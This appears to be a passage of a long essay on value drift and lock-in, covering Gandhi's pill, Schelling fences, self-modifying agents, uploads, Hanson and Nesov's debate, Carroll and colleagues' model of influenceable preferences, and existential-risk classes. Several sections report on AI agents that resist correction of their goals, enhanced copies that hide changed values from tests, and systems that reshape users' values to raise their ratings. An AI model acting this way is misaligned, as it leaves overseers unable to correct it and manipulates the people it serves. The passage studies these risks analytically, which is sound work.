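Alexander supposes that Gandhi, after thinking it over, would be willing to go down to 95% of his original pacifism. But after five pills, Gandhi is only 95% as pacifist as he was, and he doesn't mind going down to 90%. If each version of him tolerates a further drop of five points, Gandhi ends up killing people in the streets of Delhi.

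To see how every step can look like a bargain, suppose that each version measures the harm from the point where he himself starts, and that the harm of taking *n* pills is equivalent to losing $0.1 million × *n*². The original Gandhi would then judge the possible outcomes like this:

| Pills taken | Payment ($ million) | Harm by his original values | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 | +0.9 |
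| 5 | 5 | 2.5 | +2.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 20 | 20 | 40 | −20 |
| 100 | 100 | 1,000 | −900 |

He does best by stopping at five. But once he has taken five, he starts measuring again from zero, so another five look just as good to him. After twenty rounds, he has made what he considered at each round a profit of $2.5 million, but his original self would consider the whole series a loss of $900 million.

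This requires each version to ignore what the next one will do. If they all looked ahead, the man who had taken 90 pills would realise that one more would lead him to take all of the last ten, for no net gain, so he would have no reason to go on. The man at 80 would know that one more pill would take him to 90, and would stop for the same reason, and so on back to the original Gandhi, who would refuse the first pill. He would keep his pacifism but miss the $2.5 million gain from stopping at five pills.

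Alexander proposes setting a limit in advance. Gandhi could swear to take only five pills, or he could leave his dearest possessions with a friend told to destroy them if he takes a sixth. With the numbers above, the possessions would have to be worth more than $2.5 million to Gandhi after five pills, since that is what he would then expect to gain by continuing. The threat would fail if the pills also made him indifferent to his possessions.

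Alexander calls such a limit a Schelling fence, after the economist Thomas Schelling, who studied how people settle on a choice because it stands out. Someone playing a computer game late at night can always justify another ten minutes, so Alexander recommends deciding beforehand to stop at midnight. At midnight the player has to choose between going to bed and abandoning the only limit they are likely to respect.

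A rule meant to prevent value drift has to be clear enough that people can tell when they break it. Employees in a corrupt office don't measure small declines in their honesty, but one could resolve never to sign a false invoice. The Franciscans' refusal to touch money was clear in this way, though they got around it by having agents handle the money for them.

### Binding a later self

Gandhi's friend resembles the wife in a story from the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A young Russian nobleman will inherit large estates in several years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically, and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise never to consent, even if he later asks her to. He tells her that if he loses his ideals,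 she should regard the man who asks as a corrupted later self.

In middle age, he asks her to revoke the document. Normally the person who receives a promise can release the person who made it. But Parfit thinks she may feel that she made her promise to the young man, that only he could release her, and that he is no longer there to do so. Someone who thinks the young man and the middle-aged man are the same person in every way that matters will say that the middle-aged man can release her.

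The arrangement can work whichever view is right, as long as the wife keeps her word. The nobleman has moved the risk of drift from himself to her, which helps only if her values are steadier than his or she cares more about her promise than about the land.

Under the document, learning also counts as drift. Suppose he learns that the peasants' creditors would seize the land within a year, and he wants to put it in a trust that the creditors can't touch. His younger self would have been grateful for the information. He could have asked his wife for a more flexible promise, to consent only if his younger self would have agreed after hearing the same facts. But a clever husband could then invent facts, or believe convenient ones, until she gave in.

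### Choices whose effects nobody can foresee

Gandhi and the nobleman both know what they are afraid of becoming. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul argues that some of life's largest choices have to be made without that knowledge. One of her examples is an offer to become a vampire. All your friends who have accepted say that it is wonderful, but they now judge it by vampire values. You can't know what being a vampire is like until you become one, and by then you may care about different things.

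Paul thinks having a first child is similar. The usual way to choose rationally is to estimate how good and how likely each outcome is. According to Paul, a woman who has never had a child can't do this by imagining herself as a mother, because the experience is unlike any she has had and may change the preferences she would use to judge it. Paul suggests she ask instead whether she wants to find out who she would become.

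Critics answer that she can ask other parents or look at surveys of how satisfied they are. Paul replies that an average may not tell her much about her own case. Better data also wouldn't change the fact that parents judge the outcome by the values they have now. If 95% of them are glad they had children, the same might be true of people who had taken Gandhi's pill.

Becoming a parent can change what a person values, but it would be odd to call that corruption. Bostrom mentions people who don't especially like children yet but decide to have one, expecting to love it for its own sake. He suggests that such a person may already want to be someone who loves a child, or may want a role in life that requires loving one. If so, they can endorse the new love by their earlier values, and it isn't value drift. But it may also displace other values, such as concern for strangers, that they never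 agreed to give up.

### When an agent has reason to change its goals

Omohundro's argument seems to apply to any intelligent agent, but Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, proved that it depends on how the agent evaluates its plans. They modeled an agent that can, at any step, replace either its utility function, which scores what happens from 0 to 1, or its policy, the rule it uses to choose actions. The agent adds up future scores, multiplying each by a discount factor *γ* for every step it has to wait. They compared three kinds of agent:

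| Agent | Scores the future with | Expects its future actions to follow | Attitude to changing itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | the utility function it will have then | either policy | wants to |
| Ignorant | its present utility function | its present policy | indifferent |
| Realistic | its present utility function | the policy it will have then | avoids harmful changes |

Suppose a chess-playing agent finds a bug that lets it rewrite its utility function to always return 1. With a discount factor *γ* of 0.9, a score of 1 at every step adds up to 1/(1 − 0.9), or 10. If the agent expects to score 0.5 per step by playing properly, its total is 5. A hedonistic agent rewrites itself because it judges the change by the new utility function, which gives the higher total. A realistic agent uses its current utility function, which still measures success at chess. If it expects the rewritten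 agent to score 0.1 per step by that measure, the change would reduce its total from 5 to 1, so it leaves itself alone.

The ignorant agent sees no reason to exploit the bug or to avoid it, because it assumes that it will go on playing as before whatever it does to itself. It might therefore damage itself by accident.

Everitt and colleagues proved that if a realistic agent's first policy is optimal by its original utility function, every policy it later adopts will also choose the best actions by that function in all the situations that actually arise. The agent may still rewrite itself to run faster. This result covers every optimal policy for such agents, whereas an earlier one had shown only that at least one optimal policy never modifies itself.

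The proof assumes that what the agent observes doesn't depend on how it has modified itself, and that its utility function assigns no value to the modifications themselves. The first assumption excludes Gandhi's $1 million and the trading partners who inspect the agent's mind, because in both cases changing the agent's goals changes what happens to it. The second excludes an agent that wants to become compassionate. So the theorem doesn't conflict with Bostrom's exceptions, and it doesn't show that an agent would keep its goals if other people could bribe or threaten it.

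The agent also has to know what each modification will do. People know far less than that, and they don't reason consistently in any of the three ways. A man who tells himself he will be happier once he stops minding his firm's lies is reasoning like the hedonistic agent.

### Smarter uploads

The critic in the emulation thread claimed that making uploads smarter would change what they care about. One reason to expect this is that brains don't seem to keep values in a separate place. Tomasik's *Will Future Civilization Eventually Achieve Goal Preservation?* describes a brain as a collection of competing impulses whose relative strengths rise and fall. Suppose a woman gives money to beggars on impulse. An enhancement that made her better at controlling impulses might leave her less generous, even though nobody had altered her generosity directly.

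New concepts may also cause values to drift. Bostrom notes that an agent may have to translate its goals into new terms when its picture of what the world contains changes. For example, an upload devoted to his brother might learn that there are now forty copies of his brother, some of whom have changed a great deal. His old values may not determine whether his devotion extends equally to all of them or only to the one most like the brother he remembers.

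Many small enhancements could be riskier than one large one. Tomasik quotes Yudkowsky's argument that an AI which doesn't prove its changes correct will almost certainly make a mistake somewhere in a billion successive self-modifications. If each change had an independent one-in-a-million chance of corrupting the AI's values, the chance of its values surviving all billion would be about *e*⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. For a 90% chance, the risk per change would have to be about one in ten billion. Tomasik doubts that proofs will be available for the large learned systems that seem the most likely route to advanced AI, and proofs would be no easier to get for a scanned brain.

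Uploads would have some safeguards that people lack, because software can be saved and copied. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), Carl Shulman argued that competition might favour groups of related copies whose members accept deletion for the good of the group. If a member changed, the group could replace it with a copy saved earlier. Shulman thought these groups might help solve global coordination problems but might also override human values.

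The simplest safeguard is a reset. If an upload goes back to the same saved state after every period of work, its deviations can't accumulate. In the random-walk model, this means setting *r* to zero, which keeps the typical deviation at 0.1 instead of letting it reach 1 after 100 steps. But a reset also erases whatever the upload learned. The upload could leave notes for its restored self, but if its values had changed before the reset, the notes might change the restored self's values too.

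An upload could take the less drastic step of testing an enhancement on one copy before adopting it, putting the same dilemmas to the enhanced copy and an unenhanced one. This would reveal obvious damage, but the unenhanced copy may be unable to tell whether a surprising answer comes from better reasoning or different values. An enhanced copy that wanted to keep its new values could also hide them by giving the answers the unenhanced copy expected.

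Finally, copies could vote. If each of nine copies has a 10% chance of drifting each year, independently of the others, the chance that at least five drift in the same year is about one in 1,100. But if all nine use the same enhancement and it makes them all callous, nine votes are no better than one. There is also a moral objection to resets and tests that end in deletion, since each discarded copy may be a person who wants to keep living.

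### Making values last

*AGI and Lock-in* (2022), the Forethought report on long-lasting institutions by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Shulman, argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly everything people can, would make it possible to preserve almost any set of values in detail. Institutions run by AGI could then pursue those values competently for millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

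Storage is the easiest part. Suppose an archive keeps nine copies of a file, compares them every year and corrects each bit to match the majority. An error survives only if at least five copies of the same bit flip in the same year. If each copy of a bit has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping between checks, the probability of that is about 1.3 × 10⁻²⁸. For a file of a billion bits, the chance of a lasting error in a billion years is about one in eight billion. This assumes that the errors are independent and that somebody keeps running the checks.

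The Franciscans had an accurate copy of their Rule and still disagreed about what it required. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman therefore propose preserving minds as well as texts. An institution could store an emulation of its founder, or an AI that understands the founder's values, and restart it from the same state for each new question. With such an emulation, the friars could have asked Francis about the stone convents. But a restored Francis would know nothing of the intervening centuries, so someone would have to brief him, and that person could influence his answer.

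The institution would also need staff. Henry Ford II complained about a foundation whose trustees and employees had brought in their own views. AI staff could all be copies of systems with known values, and they wouldn't age or need successors from outside. If they also did the work of police and soldiers, the institution could enforce its rules without the public's cooperation.

Outsiders could still destroy the institution, as they destroyed many monasteries. A natural disaster could too, but the institution could reduce that risk by spreading its archives over many places. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think an institution with uncontested economic and military power could deal with rebels and rivals. They claim that technology would permit such an institution, without predicting that anyone will build one. Their claim depends on people learning how to give AI systems particular values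 reliably.

The author of Cold Takes had argued that this century could determine how people live for billions of years. *Weak point in “most important century”* describes his earlier discussion of lock-in as "pretty hand-wavy", since he could point only to some informal notes by Riedel. *AGI and Lock-in* provides some of the missing support, though nobody can test whether an institution would last a million years.

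Values could also last without one institution controlling everything. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), another essay in the *Better Futures* series, MacAskill argues that events this century could have effects that never fade. Until now, death has ensured that new people with new values eventually take over. Digital people might never die, and people who could edit their own minds might choose to make their values permanent. The first groups to settle distant star systems might also hold them indefinitely if defence is easier than attack. Then small differences in who held power at the start could lead to permanent differences in how people live.

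### Doubts about preservation

Tomasik agrees that future agents will have strong reasons to preserve their goals but doubts that they will find it easy. He mainly worries that there may be no single goal to preserve. A government's priorities come from millions of interacting people and organisations, and they shift as the balance among those groups shifts. An advanced civilisation might be a similar society of AI systems, in which no file contains the values of the whole. In a chaotic system like this, tiny disturbances can grow into large differences, so correcting errors in each member's memory wouldn't prevent the civilisation's goals from changing.

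Digital minds might drift faster than human ones. Tomasik points out that human brains are alike and change slowly, which helps explain why some values appear in every culture. People can rewrite software overnight, and rivals in a race may adopt improvements before checking what else those improvements change. Robin Hanson thinks designers might protect an AI's values by keeping them in a small, separate module with plenty of backups. Even then, he expects competition to change which AIs have influence.

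Preserving each agent's values exactly doesn't preserve its share of power. Christiano has argued that owners of capital may keep a roughly constant share of the world's resources once machines do the work and have the same values as their owners, but he concedes to critics that this holds only on average. Suppose a group with 1% of the world's wealth stakes all it has on each of six fair double-or-nothing bets in a row. Its average share afterwards is still 1%, but it has a 63-in-64 chance of ending up with nothing. Investors usually take smaller risks, but over a much longer period.

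These doubts apply most strongly to a world with many competing powers, whereas Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman mainly describe a world dominated by one institution. Tomasik concedes that such a government could watch its subjects constantly and edit out their rebellious impulses. He also compares preserved goals to a hole on a golf course, where a ball that rolls about for long enough may fall in and then stay there. If a civilisation has a 0.1% chance of lock-in each year, and only a one-in-a-million chance each year of escaping once locked in, it will spend about 99.9% of its time locked in over the very long run.

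But with those numbers, it would drift for 1,000 years on average before lock-in. Tomasik thinks the values it preserved might be almost completely alien to people today. He adds that it would be surprising if, of all the creatures that have lived on Earth, we were the ones whose values lasted for billions of years. That is a reasonable starting point, but a weak argument against specific evidence, such as the fact that no earlier creature could store a mind in a file. If any generation is going to fix its values permanently, some generation has to be the first that can.

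### Between drift and lock-in

Preserving values also preserves any mistakes in them. Everitt and colleagues point out that if designers give a realistic agent the wrong utility function, it will resist their attempts to correct it. An agent whose utility function changes as it learns may rewrite itself to stop learning, because its present function gives it no reason to want a different one.

The earlier random-walk model gives a rough idea of when freezing values is worthwhile. Suppose a society's values are 1 unit away from the ones its members would accept after careful thought. Each generation, random drift adds a step of 0.1, and learning removes a twentieth of the remaining distance. After about fifty generations, the typical distance settles at around 0.32. The distance would still be 1 if the society had frozen its values at the start, and about 1.4 after 100 generations if it had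 drifted without learning.

Freezing values is better than letting them change only if they are already within 0.32 of where careful thought would lead, and nobody knows how to measure that distance. A society would do better to keep learning while reducing the drift, since halving the size of the random steps would halve the final distance to 0.16. It could also learn first and fix its values afterwards, as in proposals for a period of isolated reflection. Two pieces from 2026 explore how to keep the learning without the drift.

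A LessWrong post considers what will happen if AI systems reliably want whatever people want. The writer argues that people will soon have powerful ways to alter their own desires, and that AI will influence how they use them. The post compares this to a self-driving car that steers wherever the weather vane on its bonnet points. A majority might endorse each change, but after enough changes people today would reject nearly everything about the result. The writer guesses that something like this has roughly a 50% chance of happening.

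This is Gandhi's problem on the scale of a civilisation. The writer wants values to change only for reasons that earlier generations would have endorsed after reflection. The writer tentatively suggests either anchoring values to humanity's shared genetic inheritance or fixing a few abstract features of human life and leaving the rest open.

How well this works depends on which earlier generations have to agree. If each generation needs the approval only of the one before, and each tolerates a change of 5 points, values can move without limit. If each generation needs the approval of all of the last ten, values can move at most 5 points every ten generations, so drift is slower but doesn't stop. If the first generation has a permanent veto, values can never move more than 5 points from where they began. This is a form of lock-in, but a mild one if the first generation would accept whatever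 it could learn.

One commenter objected that a superintelligent AI that really shared human values would notice the danger too, and could at least cure some diseases, prevent people from building other such systems and switch itself off. One could reply that an AI that defers to people's current wishes would have no mandate to do this if they liked how they were changing. The disagreement is about whether "sharing human values" means serving what people want at each moment or protecting what they originally wanted.

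*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026), a guest post on Forethought's newsletter, proposes giving the decisions to AI systems that can change their minds. It argues that values must either stay much as they are or drift over long periods, and that keeping them would be like the ancient Egyptians forcing theirs on every later society. If values will drift anyway, it argues, the future may look alien to us whether or not AI systems revise them, so this is no particular reason to stop them from doing so, and careful reflection is a better guide than competition.

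Bentham's Bulldog would hand control to AI systems only after they had proved trustworthy, good at philosophy and unwilling to fix their values prematurely. The systems would first make low-stakes decisions, such as how to run a company, and people would keep a legal way to take back power. If there are moral truths, the systems would pursue them. If not, they would look for a compromise between the views that people would reach on reflection. People could also keep control of the region around Earth and leave distant galaxies to the AI systems.

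The dilemma is less strict than it sounds, because a society can learn while something restrains its drift. The proposal tries to allow both, but it needs a way to recognise good moral reasoning, and even professional philosophers change their answers when they read the same cases in a different order. Bentham's Bulldog suggests asking philosophers to assess the AI systems and requiring systems from several companies to agree. But the companies have trained their systems on much of the same writing, which makes agreement weaker evidence.

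The designers of a reflective AI would also have to make its willingness to listen to arguments permanent, along with its respect for people's right to take back control. If the AI were free to revise every value, it might give up that willingness, and it would then stop learning and keep whatever values it had reached. The right to take back control would be of little use if AI systems had already persuaded people not to exercise it.

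## Whether a change of values is a loss

All of these safeguards are based on the assumption that value drift would be a loss, and not everyone agrees. In an October 2010 essay on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel answered people who had told him that building advanced AI without a proof of its safety was as bad as killing everyone. He doubted one of their premises, that human value is fragile, because human values have always changed, already take many forms and seemed to him "fairly robust".

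In *Goertzel on Friendly AI*, Robin Hanson expected competition to produce creatures whose values differ from ours and whose behaviour we would dislike. But he thought it "ok (if not ideal)" for our descendants' values to depart from ours, as ours have from our ancestors'. He thought a world government that tried to stop this would be a worse risk.

Vladimir Nesov replied to both of them in *Value Deathism*. People who believe they can't escape death often persuade themselves that it is an illusion or a good thing, and Nesov saw the same pattern in how people talk about value drift. He argued that a future shaped by people who care about different things from us will be worse by our values, and that this is a loss even if nobody can prevent it. He thought this was true whether their values changed overnight or over ten thousand years, although slow change is easier to excuse.

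The charge doesn't really fit Hanson, who concedes a loss by calling the change "not ideal" and tolerates it because he thinks preventing it would be worse. One reader remarked that being the undisputed ruler of the universe would be wonderful, but trying to become one would be counterproductive. The charge applies more to Goertzel, because the fact that values have often changed doesn't show that anything important survived the changes.

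Nesov's argument also leaves out one effect of speed. In *2012 Robin Hanson comment on “Intelligence Explosion”*, Hanson pointed out that when values change faster, older people live to see younger and more powerful generations adopt values they dislike. In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future* (2023), he considers a world where a decade brings as much cultural change as a thousand years would at current rates, so someone who spent sixty years there would live through 6,000 years' worth. Slow change spares people this conflict, but most people also care what happens after they die. As one of Nesov's defenders observed, nobody would accept $1,000 in exchange for having their family tortured a minute after their own death.

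### Disputes about facts and disputes about standards

One reader of *Value Deathism* said that their values were simply better than their ancestors' because they had better information. This reader was willing to let the ancestors judge, and predicted that they would agree if they knew what we know. Whether they would agree is a question of fact. If they would accept a particular change in values for this reason, the change was learning and nothing was lost.

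It is hard to say how much past change was like this. Frank Lantz's *Tales from the Drift Wars* paraphrases a conversation between Hanson and the writer Zvi Mowshowitz. Mowshowitz said that an average ancient Greek or Egyptian, after a temporary shock, would come to endorse most modern attitudes, including opposition to slavery. Someone who had worshipped Apollo for practical benefits would stop once they learned there weren't any. Hanson answered that the ancients would mind that people no longer worship their gods, defer to their elders or put family duty before romance. He said people didn't hold most of their attitudes to marriage, war and death for practical reasons, so new facts might not change their minds. He also thinks people seldom change their values because of arguments and mostly go along with the world around them.

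Our approval of past changes in values is poor evidence of whether they were losses or gains. In the earlier random-walk model, the values of people in generation 100 are typically 1.0 away from those of generation 0, about 0.7 from those of generation 50 and 0.1 from those of their parents. To them, history looks like steady progress towards their own values, though every step was random. People in generation 200 would see the same progress towards theirs and would regard generation 100 as backward.

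Another reader granted that drift was bad, "literally speaking", but wanted people who had seen the future to make the decisions there. Nesov could accept this, since a fixed standard can itself call for change. But trusting people because they have seen more gives us no reason to trust changes in their values that have some other cause, just as wanting a jury to decide a case doesn't mean accepting the verdict of a bribed jury.

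A third reader disputed the standard, arguing that a future is "worse" only by somebody's values, and that after drift it is worse by the old values and better by the new ones. That is correct, but someone deciding today has no neutral viewpoint to adopt, just as Gandhi had none when he refused the pill.

Yet most people don't always judge a change of values by the values they held before it. One commenter asked whether anyone felt worse off for having come to value sex at puberty. Children don't choose this change, and many find the idea disgusting, but few adults think they lost anything by it. Few people would even think to ask the child's opinion, and I doubt this is because the child lacks information or wants to grow up.

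Hanson's later appeal to fairness also concerns the standard. He argues that because our ancestors took the risk that we would forget what they cared about, we should let our descendants choose what they become. If every generation could set its successors' values, the people of 1400 could have set ours, and anyone who objects to that would have to explain why our generation should be an exception.

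But our ancestors mostly couldn't have stopped our values from changing, so they weren't doing us a favour. Hanson himself thinks most people would have voted against most past changes if they had understood what was coming. Fairness is also a weak argument for letting selection continue, because our descendants don't choose what they become under selection either.

### How much of a value has to survive

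Hanson made the appeal to fairness in a debate with the AI researcher Katja Grace, and Lantz paraphrases that debate too. Grace thought it would be bad if most of the far future went to value systems that produced nothing she considered good. Hanson asked her what had to survive. Someone who loves a hip-hop song may not mind if people forget it, as long as they still like hip-hop. They may not even mind losing hip-hop if people still like music, or losing music if people enjoy something else complex that takes skill. Hanson said he knew of no principle for deciding where to stop.

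Grace answered that you have a reason to preserve whatever you do value. She didn't mind which foods she enjoyed, but she wanted to go on having food that she enjoyed. This is sensible, but it doesn't settle how specifically to describe what someone values, and the size of a loss depends on that. If everyone gave up hip-hop for opera, a hip-hop lover would have lost everything if what they valued was hip-hop itself, but nothing if it was having music they enjoyed.

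She was surer about extreme cases. She wouldn't like a world in which nothing happened except that a number in a ledger got bigger, even though she couldn't say exactly what it lacked. That seems enough to show that some changes would be losses, even if nobody can say exactly where losses begin.

Hanson would still rather let values evolve than try to stop them from changing. In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023), he argues that natural selection favours caring about one's descendants, even very different ones, over caring about one's own generation. This might explain why some people feel as he does, but people have no reason to want something just because selection favours it.

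When Grace suggested delaying change to gain more control over it, Hanson doubted that the delay would help in the long run. He said people in 1960 probably wouldn't have learned much if they had spent twenty years thinking about computers before building any more. A commenter on *Robin Hanson and I talk about AI risk* was more hopeful that people could learn to judge particular directions of drift before allowing much of it, and thought this was worth more than ten years out of a billion.

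### With and without moral truths

Suppose that in three hundred years nobody cares about privacy. People live in glass houses and like it. Whether they have lost anything depends partly on what makes something valuable.

Moral realists think some things are right or wrong whatever anyone believes. On this view, the people in glass houses have made a mistake if privacy matters in itself, and corrected one if it doesn't. Neither our attachment to privacy nor their contentment without it settles the question, so realists should care whether the process that changes values responds to moral truth. Careful thought and experience might bring values closer to that truth, but birth rates and fashions would do so only by luck, which gives realists good reason to worry about drift. They also have less reason than Nesov to hold on to present values, which could be wrong.

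If values depend on attitudes instead, the answer depends on whose attitudes count, and at what time. Giving up privacy is a loss by the standards of people today, but not by those of whoever is alive at the time. The second standard also implies that people could improve the world by making their children easier to please. A third possibility is to apply the test for drift and ask what people today would accept on reflection. They might give up privacy if they learned that nobody in the future misuses what they see, or they might still want it.

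Some people are optimistic about this test because they think most bad values come from mistakes about the world or about moral philosophy, which reflection should correct. But the test may give no single answer, for the same reason that reflective equilibrium may not.

### Legitimate and illegitimate change

One way to avoid judging the new values is to judge how people came to hold them. In *Premise one* and the posts that follow it, Ammann (2023) argues that people's values really are malleable and that only some changes to them are legitimate. She illustrates this with three people who come to love jazz.

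Ammann compares three people who come to love jazz. Daniel is bored by it but suspects he is missing something, so he spends weeks listening to it and going to concerts until he loves it. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love it. Finley watches the jazz videos that a recommendation system shows them and becomes obsessed. Ammann thinks Daniel's change is legitimate, Elsa's isn't and Finley's is somewhere in between. She proposes judging such changes by how far the person directs the process and whether they can slow, stop or redirect it.

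Ammann presents this test as a starting point. Even a button that made everyone in the world peaceful would fail it, because nobody could back out. A commenter compared some good changes to a hanging bridge, where stopping halfway is dangerous. Ammann accepts that her test would rule out some changes people might welcome, because she thinks giving up on legitimacy risks much worse outcomes.

The man who stopped caring about honesty in a crooked office is a harder case. Nobody drugged him, and he could have resigned on any day in those ten years. He didn't, because he hardly noticed that he was changing, so being able to stop the change was of little use to him.

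Chatbots may raise the same problem. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) describes an experiment in which one condition was meant to make people's moral judgements stricter and another more lenient. The shifts were still there 14 days later, and the researchers warn that users might not be aware of such influence.

A person's feeling that a new value is really theirs isn't a reliable guide either. Under the rules Sharma and colleagues used to rate conversations with Claude, a change counts as genuine moral learning if the user reflects on the AI's view and feels that the new position authentically represents their values. A skilful manipulator would try to produce that feeling. A change also counts if it follows from correcting a factual mistake, which is easier to check.

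Facts can't always decide whether a change of values is a loss. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) points out that a change in values, as opposed to learning, leaves a person's preferences no better informed than before. An AI assistant that served its user's current preferences might change them, so its designers would still need to decide which changes were legitimate.

### Rules for serving someone who changes

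In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), Carroll, Foote and colleagues tried to state such decisions mathematically. In their model, an AI system's actions can change both the world and the person who judges the system. They compared eight rules for choosing whose judgement the system should serve.

In one of their examples, a system decides at each step, say each day, whether to show Bob conspiracy theories. If it does, he is a conspiracy theorist the next day, and if it doesn't, he is his ordinary self. Ordinary Bob gives a day without conspiracy theories 10 points and a day with them −100. Bob the conspiracy theorist gives a day with them 100 points and a day without them −100. If Bob starts as his ordinary self, the totals for five days are:

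| Who gives the scores | Conspiracy theories every day | None |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bob | −500 | 50 |
| Bob the conspiracy theorist | 500 | −500 |
| Bob as he is each day | 300 | 50 |

The total of 300 is −100 for the first day, when Bob still hates the material, plus 100 for each of the other four. A system that maximises his day-to-day satisfaction will therefore convert him. It wouldn't do so over two days, because conversion would total 0 instead of 20, but it would over three or more. A system that serves the values Bob ends up with will also convert him, since 500 is more than 50.

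A system that keeps to Bob's original scores, as Nesov would presumably prefer, leaves him alone. But if Bob had already been a conspiracy theorist when the system learned his preferences, it would try to keep him that way, and would convert him back if he ever stopped believing in conspiracy theories.

Carroll and colleagues then use the same numbers in a different story. Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She hates the nudges then, but once she has some energy she wants more of them. Many people who would protect Bob would nudge Diana, and no rule that uses only the scores can give both answers. The cases must differ in something outside the table, perhaps that conspiracy theories are mostly false, or that Diana may have signed up for the trainer because she knew how she would feel on the couch.

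Serving someone's original values can also destroy those values. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from Derek Parfit in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. His AI assistant can motivate him to become one, but once he lives as a poet he hates it. An assistant that served his original preferences would push him to become a poet and keep him writing even though he no longer wanted to.

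Each of the eight rules either encourages influence that people may not want or makes the system too cautious to be much use. The most cautious rule lets the system act only if every version of the person would prefer the result to what would have happened without it. Under that rule, the system would do nothing in either Bob's or Diana's case.

Carroll and colleagues suggest that their model could also describe a society whose values change. The cautious rule would be even harder to apply there, because there may be no equivalent of doing nothing. For example, parents who refuse to teach their children any values still influence what the children come to value. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic, since people manage to help friends whose preferences change without having a theory for it.

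### One generation ruling the rest

A society that found a satisfactory rule would still have to decide who applied it. In *The Abolition of Man*, C. S. Lewis worried that power over nature is always power of some people over others, especially of earlier generations over later ones. He imagined one generation learning to make its descendants whatever it pleased, so that a few hundred "conditioners" would rule billions of people not yet born. Those people might have wonderful machines, but the conditioners would already have decided how the machines would be used.

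Lewis believed in an objective moral law, which he called the Tao. In his example, a Roman father who sincerely believes that it is noble to die for one's country passes on what he takes to be the truth, like a grown bird teaching a young one to fly. A father who doesn't believe it but finds it useful for his son to is more like a poultry-keeper, who raises birds for purposes they know nothing about. Lewis thought that conditioners, the people who shape later generations' values, could only act in this second way once they had stopped believing in the Tao.

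The philosopher Joe Carlsmith takes the worry seriously, particularly if there are moral truths that people might lose sight of. But he thinks Lewis has little to offer if there are no such truths, because Lewis's argument would then condemn ordinary parents too. A mother can't only help a small child see what follows from the child's own values, because the child doesn't have settled values yet. Carlsmith places young children somewhere between a lump of clay and a fully formed agent, and thinks adults are still partly clay too.

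Carlsmith also distinguishes changing a person from deciding who will exist. Breaking into a woman's house and altering her brain so that she loves joy instead of paperclips would override what she wants, whereas creating someone who loves joy overrides nobody. The creator foresees that this person will choose joy, but Carlsmith argues that they choose it as freely as anyone chooses anything, because everyone's values have causes they didn't pick.

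This distinction answers the charge of slavery better than it answers the worry about power. If a ruler created a billion people who loved obeying him above all else, he would have altered none of them, but most people would still object. Carlsmith accepts that the distinction doesn't solve all of Lewis's problems. He also notes that even if everyone alive voted on future values, they would be a tiny minority of the people affected.

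Lewis's conditioners would have a power that no generation has had. On the Effective Altruism Forum, Ben Garfinkel argues that as long as competition is strong or values drift at random, no generation gets to choose the future. Nobody decided, for instance, that complex states would arise or that slavery would become common. So it is unclear what people mean when they fear that AI will make humanity lose control of its future.

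Garfinkel adds that having less freedom to choose an outcome is different from getting a worse one. He also thinks that value drift has mattered less than technology and economic growth, and that these caused many changes in values. He roughly guesses that without technology and economic growth, the average societies of 10,000 BC and AD 1000 would have differed less than half as much. Another commenter replied that people in India have long eaten much less meat than people in southern China, where the climate and crops are similar. Garfinkel agreed that such differences can matter a great deal and last for centuries, but he thought technology mattered more over longer periods.

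Garfinkel suggests some clearer versions of the fear. Even the most powerful people might have unusually little influence over their own lives. Future people might be unusually dissatisfied with their world, though this version uses their own standards, so value drift that left everyone content wouldn't count as a loss. Or humanity might miss a rare chance to coordinate and settle its own future. Garfinkel points out that missing this chance would be bad only if the generation that had it would have chosen something better than what happens anyway.

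## Whether lasting drift is an existential risk distinct from extinction

People who agree that losing a value would be bad can still disagree about whether it belongs in the same class as human extinction. When Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" in *Existential risks* (2002), he compared dangers to humanity with dangers to one person. For one person, a terminal outcome could be death, a permanent brain injury, or a life sentence in prison. An existential risk threatens all of humanity with something equally final. Of these outcomes, the closest to value drift would be a brain injury that left someone healthy but indifferent to everyone they had loved.

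### Classes of catastrophe

In 2013, Bostrom divided existential catastrophes into four classes. He defined them by technological maturity, the stage at which a civilisation has nearly all the productive power and control over nature that it could ever have. Drift could lead to any of the four:

| Class | What happens | How drift could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | Humanity dies out before reaching maturity | People stop caring whether anyone comes after them |
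| Permanent stagnation | Humanity survives but never reaches maturity | People stop valuing discovery and never start again |
| Flawed realisation | Humanity reaches maturity in a form that is terribly and permanently flawed | Values drift, then somebody makes the new ones permanent |
| Subsequent ruination | Humanity reaches maturity with good prospects, then ruins them | A good civilisation drifts afterwards |

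In *The precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) describes an existential catastrophe as humanity getting locked into a bad set of futures. These may contain no humans, no civilisation, or what he calls an unrecoverable dystopia, an intact civilisation with little or no value.

Ord sorts dystopias by how many of their inhabitants want them. An undesired dystopia is one that none of them want. In a toy example by Scott Alexander, everyone must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day and help to kill anyone who breaks the rules. They all hate this, but nobody dares to be the first to stop. In an enforced dystopia, such as the one in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, a few people impose their wishes on the rest. A desired dystopia is one that most of its inhabitants want.

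Drift leads most naturally to a desired dystopia, because people's values can change to suit the way they live. Those changed values also make the dystopia hard to escape, because people who are content with their lives have no reason to plan a revolt, as a tyrant's subjects might.

### Continuing drift and lock-in

Drift would be an existential catastrophe only if it caused a large and permanent loss, which implies a point after which recovery is impossible.

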